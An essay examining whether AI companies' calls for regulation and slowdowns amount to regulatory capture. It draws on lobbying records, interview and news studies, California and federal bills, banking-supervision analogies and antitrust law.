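Meat inspection is a harder case. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public with its account of Chicago's meatpacking plants, and in 1906 Congress ordered federal inspection of meat. In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Lindsey describes how the largest packers first opposed inspection, then supported it to win back customers, provided taxpayers paid for it. Smaller packers still had to bring their plants up to standard, which cost them more in proportion to their size. Lindsey's sources for this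 account are a 1963 book by the historian Gabriel Kolko and an unpublished paper.

The packers plainly wanted taxpayers to pay the inspectors, and they got their way. It is much less clear that the law as a whole moved away from the public interest, because people also wanted safe meat. Higher costs for small packers do not prove that the large ones intended to ruin them. The law did not cover packers that sold only within one state, so many small ones escaped it. The industry won a valuable concession in a law that probably benefited the public, which is very different from what happened with the airlines.

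### Rules heavy enough to shut out rivals

A cost that is the same for every company takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a safety law costs each AI developer $5 million a year for audits, paperwork and staff, and that each of the three companies below made a profit of 20% of revenue before the law. All the numbers are invented.

| Yearly revenue | Profit before the law | Cost of the law as a share of revenue | Profit if everyone must comply | Profit if companies below $500 million are exempt |
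|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $2 billion | 0.05% | $1.995 billion | $1.995 billion |
| $490 million | $98 million | 1% | $93 million | $98 million |
| $20 million | $4 million | 25% | Loss of $1 million | $4 million |

Without an exemption, the law turns the smallest company's profit into a loss. The cost barely affects the largest company, which could gain overall if the smallest closed and its customers switched to it.

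The exemption solves this problem but creates a smaller one. If the middle company's revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million, it would have to comply, and its profit would fall from $98 million to $97 million. Its profit would not exceed $98 million until its revenue passed $515 million. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing in the duties.

Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, so a company with a very capable model and few customers would escape most of them. A threshold based on training compute or cost would cover that company without burdening ordinary start-ups. If a newcomer spends $1 billion to train a frontier model, $5 million in compliance costs adds only 0.5%. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, although critics warned that it would crush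 small companies.

Delay can protect large companies more than paperwork does. Suppose a law makes every developer wait 90 days before releasing a model. An established company can keep selling its older models. A newcomer that spends $30 million a month and has nothing else to sell must find another $90 million. Amodei's proposed waiting period would avoid most of this harm, because the company could still sell the new model during it.

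*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology usually end up protecting the companies that dominate it. Its main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer had paid for a ballot measure on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own law before voters could approve the measure. Industry lobbyists helped word the law, added exceptions and softened the requirements. The state itself then projected that small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs.

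Dickinson accepts that the law gave people new rights over their data. His example also shows both kinds of capture, since lobbyists weakened the rules for everybody and the remaining costs fell hardest on small firms. He would leave new technology mostly to general laws, such as those on fraud and injury, because the alternative is "whatever Google might wish the law to be". But this advice also suits companies that want no new law.

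### Rules made weak or never passed

SB 1047 shows how a rule can be narrowed as a bill moves through the legislature. An early version covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it had used less compute. This clause would have dealt with the bill's greatest weakness, its fixed compute threshold. Lindsey reports that legislators removed the clause in 2024 after pressure from technology companies and trade associations.

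The companies' intent and its effect are fairly clear in this case, but the harm to the public is debatable. As training got cheaper, the clause could eventually have brought universities and small companies under the bill. Developers would also have had to guess how well a model would perform before training it. A legislator could have voted to remove the clause for those reasons alone.

Capture is even harder to prove when no law passes. Lobbying may have defeated a bill, but most bills fail anyway. A researcher would need to know what the legislature would have done without the lobbying, which nobody can observe.

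### What 17 experts said

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) is a first look at regulatory capture in American AI policy, based on 17 interviews from January and February 2024. Wei, Ezell and colleagues spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

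Most interviewees feared that the industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products for this to be a goal. The other, an economist, thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run cost billions of dollars.

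The interviewees gave several reasons why a company might still ask for regulation. It might care about public safety, or want to embarrass a competitor whose behaviour was unpopular. It might also want the law to require what it already did, so that only its rivals would have to spend money to comply.

Wei and colleagues also asked how companies influenced policy.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that called it important, out of 17 |
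|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing regulation as a way to lose to China | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Funding or working with academics | 10 |
| Controlling what officials know about AI systems | 9 |
| The prestige of technical experts and chief executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

One of the congressional staffers said companies "prefer to have fights" over technical details. The companies know far more about their systems than any official, so an official who argues over those details usually loses. Other interviewees said companies published their own safety policies early, which gave lawmakers a ready-made model for regulation. SB 53, under which companies write their own safety plans, follows that model quite closely.

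The numbers measure which channels these experts worried about, which may not be the ones that worked. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and showed them a list of channels before asking which mattered. Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Together they named 14 goals for AI regulation, so any two of them might disagree about whether a particular law had moved away from the public interest. The interviews took place before any of the main laws on frontier AI had taken effect.

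### What 100 news articles show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They picked 25 at random from a collection that experts had compiled on the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two researchers read each article and marked any of 27 methods of influence it described, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and sponsoring research.

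The researchers found 249 instances. The most common types involved influencing public debate and either breaking existing laws or interpreting them self-servingly. In 49 of the articles, someone defended the industry's position with a familiar argument, most often that regulation stifles innovation or is needless red tape. The researchers also recorded governments repeating the industry's arguments as their own, which suggests that some officials already agreed with the industry.

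The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters stories, and officials moving to or from industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The articles were also difficult to judge. Before discussing their answers, the two readers marked exactly the same methods in 21 articles, some of the same methods in 44, and none of the same methods in 35.

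The list of methods is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition. It includes exaggerating what AI can do and complaining about unfair treatment, which companies can do without changing any rules. Breaking copyright law is not necessarily capture either. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, though they still want governments to treat it as an emergency. Their count is useful as a catalogue of tactics, but it can't show how often those tactics succeed.

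### What companies spend

Industry has far more lobbyists than anyone else. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and companies and their associations had hired 85% of them. Industry also accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year.

OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic spent $720,000, according to company disclosures. Meta spent $24.4 million, but that total covers all its lobbying, including on children's safety and tax.

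Campaign money has since far exceeded these sums. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

Political money can influence legislators before anyone spends it. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that many elected officials took this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a legislator decided not to introduce a bill because of such a warning, donation records would not show it.

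### Money, jobs and open records

Government needs experts who don't depend on the industry, and they are scarce. Academics often need the companies' computers to study large models, and some companies have helped pay for technical staff in Congress. One researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and learning that a large share had. Public money for research and computing would help, as would stable budgets for regulators, and neither requires proof of capture first.

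Limits on officials moving to industry are harder to design. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is only a reason for suspicion. A ban on such moves would discourage people with technical skills from working for the government, which already struggles to hire them. A reasonable compromise is to make officials wait a year or two before working for a company they regulated.

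A cheaper measure is for regulators to disclose their meetings with companies and publish the drafts that companies send them, along with all submitted comments. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that this would be enough. One pointed out that companies have the most influence before a draft exists, when officials are deciding what the problem is. Open records would still be a large improvement on the White House's framework for testing models, which is unpublished, so outsiders can't check it for capture.

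Airline deregulation is the best evidence that capture can be undone. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* recounts the well-known history. Congressional hearings exposed how the board protected the airlines, economists supplied the analysis, and reformers such as Alfred Kahn took over the board. Congress then abolished it. This took forty years and depended on someone outside the agency being willing to examine it. ProMarket's article supports a proposal to give inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US government departments, the job of examining agencies for capture.

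### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve the problem that only the AI companies know what their systems can do, but they would work every day alongside the people they were judging. American bank regulators have kept examiners inside the largest banks for decades, with mixed results.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One said that within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen capture set in. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs, who had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. Segarra said managers had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New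 York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

Examiners who work inside a company can also miss the problem. In 2012, two regulators had about 110 examiners at JPMorgan, but none sat with the London traders who lost more than $6 billion that year. An evaluator at an AI company could likewise spend months with the safety team and never see the training run that posed the danger.

Since 2005, US law has barred senior bank examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator. But the hope of a job may not be the main reason regulators are lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave when they took turns inspecting the same American banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. The paper found no sign that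 state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State regulators seemed to worry more about the local economy. An evaluator who believes that an AI company is the most careful in the industry, or that the country needs it to beat China, could likewise be lenient without wanting anything in return.

AI evaluators are in a weaker position than bank examiners if the company they evaluate chooses them, pays them and decides whether to invite them back. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and a regulator could choose the evaluators and move them to another company every year or two. Some knowledge would be lost with each move, since new evaluators need months to learn how a company's systems work. The evaluators would also need the right to report a serious danger to the regulator without the company's permission.

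The banking study suggests another safeguard: two teams with different employers could take turns inspecting each AI company. People noticed how lenient the state examiners were only because federal examiners were inspecting the same banks. If one team kept finding fewer problems than the other, the regulator would know to check whether that team was too lenient.

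## Whether the AI companies' calls to slow down serve themselves

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture in AI dates from 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most capable models. The agency would set safety standards and take licences away from companies that broke them. Altman also wanted independent audits. IBM's witness at the same hearing opposed a new agency and preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

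Critics called the idea a moat, business slang for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Twelve days earlier, somebody had leaked a memo by a Google researcher who argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had one, because free models that anyone could download were catching up. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, compared a licence to train models to a licence to write code, and thought it would concentrate power in a few companies. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. (Hugging Face and Meta both depended on open models, so these critics had interests too.)

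Altman had told the senators that the rules should apply to the leading companies and spare small firms and open-source projects. That only partly answers the charge, because an open-source project that reached the frontier would still have needed a licence, and that was the kind of competitor the memo described. Altman later changed his mind, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous".

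### The critics of 2026

The charge of self-interest came back with the July 2026 letter. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Most of the people who signed don't run a company, but Amodei does, and Anthropic didn't announce a delay until four months later. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts said that a company stopping alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. That is a fair argument against a long pause, but it doesn't explain why nobody offered a short one in July.

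Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, thought it outrageous that the two leading labs wanted Washington to promote limits on the whole industry. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), he also warned against surrendering to a global body that would not restrain China. The letter asked only for tools, not for such a body, so this warning applies better to some of the later plans.

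Amodei's September essay drew the harshest reply. David Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also said that METR, the group Amodei had suggested as an embedded evaluator, was entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson took up the argument in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), writing that large companies can easily afford audits but start-ups can't, and that evaluators and advisers would come from non-profits that Anthropic's investors fund. He thought Meta had the most to lose because of its open models.

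Erickson also described what looked to him like a campaign. On 8 September a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives", and Sanders introduced his bill within days. The first three accounts to share Coxon's post belonged to people whose groups get money through a fund that directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Coxon had once held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another Anthropic investor.

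These connections are a good reason for groups to disclose their funding, but they are weak evidence of a plot to enrich Anthropic. Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose proposals would stop much of Anthropic's business, and an investor who cared only about his shares would hardly pay for that. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk reports.

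Erickson also brought up Anthropic's coming share sale, and one could read the company's June proposal as advertising for it. A company that warns its product may soon be too powerful to control is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. The dates loosely fit this reading, as Moon (2026) reported the proposal on 5 June in *Anthropic proposes a global slowdown of AI development*, and Anthropic sold its shares in November.

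Amodei published his most demanding proposals and announced the training delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company already had the money from the sale. This suggests that the sale was not the only motive for slowing down. However, the delay did not visibly cost shareholders anything. Parekh notes that the price was up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but it suggests that investors did not expect the new limits to hurt the company.

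### What each motive predicts

We can't observe executives' motives directly, but different motives should lead a company to support different rules. Critics usually contrast wanting to keep rivals out with sincere worry about the risk. A company might also want mild rules for all companies, including itself, which is what most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed expected.

| Question | If the aim is to keep rivals out | If the aim is to keep rules light | If the worry is sincere |
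|---|---|---|---|
| Should rules cover small and open-model developers? | Yes | No | Only if their models are dangerous |
| Should audits be demanding? | Yes, if rivals find them harder to pass | No | Yes |
| Should the government be able to stop the company's own training? | No | No | Yes |
| Should the company stay liable for harm? | No | No | Yes |

A company can have several motives at once, and its staff can disagree. Public statements are weaker evidence than lobbying, because a company risks nothing by supporting a law that has no chance of passing.

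### Lobbying in California and Europe

California's SB 1047 was a good test of whether large AI companies wanted regulation in order to burden small rivals. Its $100 million threshold already spared small developers, so a company with that aim would have asked for a lower one, and there is no sign that any large company did. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI had asked for licensing a year earlier, but it opposed SB 1047 even though the bill required no licences. It argued that AI safety was a matter for Congress, which had passed no law on the subject.

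Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is disputed. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that the company publicly opposed the bill and then endorsed SB 53, a far weaker law. Amodei gave his account in a post on 7 December, translated in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He writes that every large company hated the bill, and that he expected a veto unless at least one of them became neutral. He says he spent hours a day for several weeks reading the bill, talking to the other companies and writing alternatives. He also read about regulatory capture and concluded that it is real in some industries, but that the way critics apply it to AI makes little sense.

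In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill only with changes, including dropping a planned regulator and preventing the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Anthropic wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it anyway. Lansing does not mention the August letter. Amodei presents the changes as a compromise to save the bill, but leaves out that they also reduced what the state could do to Anthropic.

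Amodei gives a similar account of SB 53, writing that Anthropic had worked on a stronger draft but the bill's author had to weaken it until a second large company would at least stay neutral. He adds that the law's success helped Anthropic promote stronger bills in five other states, and that Anthropic played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. If this is right, Anthropic has supported tougher rules for itself as they became politically possible.

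In Europe, OpenAI's lobbying looks like an attempt to keep the rules light. In 2022 the company told EU officials that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk, according to a June 2023 report in *Time*. The high-risk label would have brought strict duties under the AI Act. About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

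Small companies lobbied too. Mistral, a French start-up known for its open models, helped persuade its government to resist binding rules on general-purpose models in late 2023. The EU's final AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. When the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and Meta refused. If the code was meant to shut out small companies, it is hard to explain why Mistral accepted it and a company as large as Meta did not.

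### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier models, eight days apart. The main difference, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is that an evaluator could not stop a company from releasing a model under OpenAI's plan, while the government could block or reverse a release under Anthropic's. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Two days after Axios' report, the Commerce Department used its export powers to force Anthropic's best models off the market.

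On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026) describes its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

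Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate models? | Organisations with a licence | Organisations that certify themselves |
| Who decides to block a model? | The commerce secretary, with a court challenge afterwards | A federal court, which owes the secretary no deference |
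| Can the regulator set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| How well does it cover security, escaped models and automated research? | Less well | Better |

The court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. Both bills would override some state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also have kept state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought Anthropic's bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

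The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to shut out rivals. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected auditors without licences to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Cheap audits would suit start-ups as well as Anthropic, and a company trying to keep out competitors would want expensive ones. The terms look much more like an attempt to keep the rules light. Hashim explains them by saying that Anthropic, after its treatment in June, cared most about protecting itself from the government.

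*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defending the draft. Cimino wrote that it only put the June plan into legal language, that its thresholds came from California law, and that courts should guard against abuse of a power to halt models. He promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Mowshowitz replied that when a catastrophe is possible, the government must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He added that the government's only source of information about what was happening inside the company might be an evaluator the company had picked.

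Amodei went further in his December post, where he accepted responsibility for the draft, said he had not read it, and called its treatment of state laws too broad. He still defended the courts' role, arguing that an agency that can block models at will may become lax because it never has to explain itself, while one that must convince a judge has to be rigorous. This is a reasonable point, but it doesn't require a judge to rule before the agency acts. An agency that had to justify its order to a court a week later would need good reasons too, and the model would be offline in the meantime.

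### Power to block training

Amodei's November essay is the best evidence for sincerity. According to Parekh, Amodei would let the government block an internal training run as well as a release, and companies would have to assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of training or internal use. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. A company that wanted protection from competitors or light regulation should oppose giving the government this power, because it covers the internal work that keeps the company ahead.

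Amodei's second essay also addresses two of the earlier complaints. Erickson had noted that the first essay left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits. Amodei now writes, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from being sued for harm. He also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further.

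Whether a slowdown favours the leading company, as a sceptic might argue, depends on the rule. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival. If both must wait 90 days before using each new model for research, Anthropic stays roughly six months ahead. But suppose the government stops any company that reaches a certain capability until its safeguards are good enough, and those safeguards take a year to develop. Anthropic gets there first and has to stop, and the rival catches up six months later. Amodei wants both rules, but for setting the general pace he prefers capability thresholds to caps on research compute. That is an odd choice for someone trying to protect a lead, unless he expects Anthropic's safeguards to pass first. He may well expect that, since Anthropic markets itself as the careful company.

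So far, none of this has required Anthropic to give up much. No bill contains exactly what Amodei describes, and the president has said he opposes robust regulation. Amodei promises that Anthropic will support or try to amend state and federal bills according to how well they fit his five principles. Anthropic's lobbying on those bills in 2027 will be a much better test of its motives than the essay.

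OpenAI's record is weaker. Parekh notes that its November essay gives the government no role and proposes no enforcement. Brockman, who co-wrote the essay, has also helped fund Leading the Future, which backs candidates who favour light regulation. OpenAI did pause some of its own training this year, so at least some people there take the danger seriously, but its political record mostly fits a company that would rather avoid binding rules.

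### Open models and the split at Meta

Days before the pacing letter, nearly every big technology company signed a separate letter asking the Trump administration to protect models with public weights. The AI Daily Brief reports that Nvidia and Microsoft led it, OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign. A company that wanted to use safety rules against competitors that release their weights would not have signed, so OpenAI's signature is evidence against that motive, while Anthropic's absence is consistent with it.

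That week, Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models that officials were considering, because criminals and hostile governments would ignore it. The ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors from the American market. He asked for compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with stricter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. Distillation rules would protect Anthropic's business. The tests would probably be harder for open developers to pass, since they can't monitor a model or repair its safeguards after people have downloaded it. But that is also a real safety problem, so Amodei's position is consistent with either self-interest or concern about safety. His opposition to the ban is better evidence against self-interest, because Anthropic rejected an advantage the government might have given it.

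Meta's leaders disagreed in public. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the pacing letter the same day Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zuckerberg said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Zhao's signature is hard to explain as company strategy, but Zuckerberg's position matches the interests of a company that was behind the leading labs and had built much of its reputation on open models. If commercial interest is a reason to distrust Amodei's calls for rules, it is also a reason to distrust Zuckerberg's opposition to them.

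### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, courts treat the agreement as illegal without asking whether it did any good. They judge other agreements by weighing their effects on competition. An agreement among several AI companies not to train better models could be judged either way. Executives who take part in a cartel can go to prison for up to ten years, and people who lose money can sue for three times their losses.

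Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978, refusing to accept that competition itself was bad for safety. Regulators have also acted against companies that agreed to slow technology down. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required. An AI slowdown is meant to make models safer, whereas the carmakers' slowdowns made cars dirtier, but the AI companies would have to persuade a court of that difference.

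Without an exemption, each company can still slow down on its own, and all of them can obey a law that limits training. They can also lobby for such a law together, because American courts protect joint appeals to the government even when the result would reduce competition. The July letter was therefore legally safe. A company that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do the same takes more risk, because US officials have sometimes treated offers of this kind as invitations to collude.

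Congress has allowed exceptions to antitrust law before. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and emergencies, and gives companies that keep to the terms a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must announce the agreement and attend the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the pandemic.

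An exemption for AI could follow the same pattern. It would list the subjects companies may discuss, such as limits on training and safety test results, and forbid talk of prices, customers or pay. Any developer could join. Officials would attend the meetings and publish the terms, and the exemption would end after a year or two unless Congress renewed it.

Critics have good reasons to be wary even of that. Suppose four companies each spend $20 billion a year on training, mostly to avoid losing customers to one another. If they all agree to spend half as much, each keeps its customers and saves $10 billion, while the customers wait longer for better models. Even if the companies cared only about safety when they signed the agreement, the savings would give them a reason to keep it after the danger had passed. Antitrust exemptions can also last for decades. Congress gave insurers a partial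 one in 1945 and did not take it away from health insurers until 2021. A law that limited training directly would avoid most of these problems, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

### Supporters with nothing to gain

Many people who want a pause have no stake in an AI company. Yudkowsky and Soares would shut down the whole frontier industry, including Anthropic, and Sanders would threaten its executives with prison. Some are also the companies' harshest critics, and safety advocates attacked Anthropic's leaked bill most fiercely. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that so much agreement among bitter rivals was a warning people should take seriously. People can also distrust the companies and still want rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulating AI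 but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

A company can also profit from a rule that the public needs. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, resisted limits on them for years. In 1986 it began to support an international agreement, partly because it hoped to sell the substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Historians still argue about how much profit motivated DuPont's change of position, but the treaty was justified whatever the motive because the chemistry behind it was correct.

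Amodei admits in his December post that Anthropic is not free of bias, and asks critics not to dismiss its views for that reason alone. That is fair as long as critics can read what the company proposes. In October, a leak gave critics the text of the company's bill, and the text alone was enough for them to find what was wrong with it.
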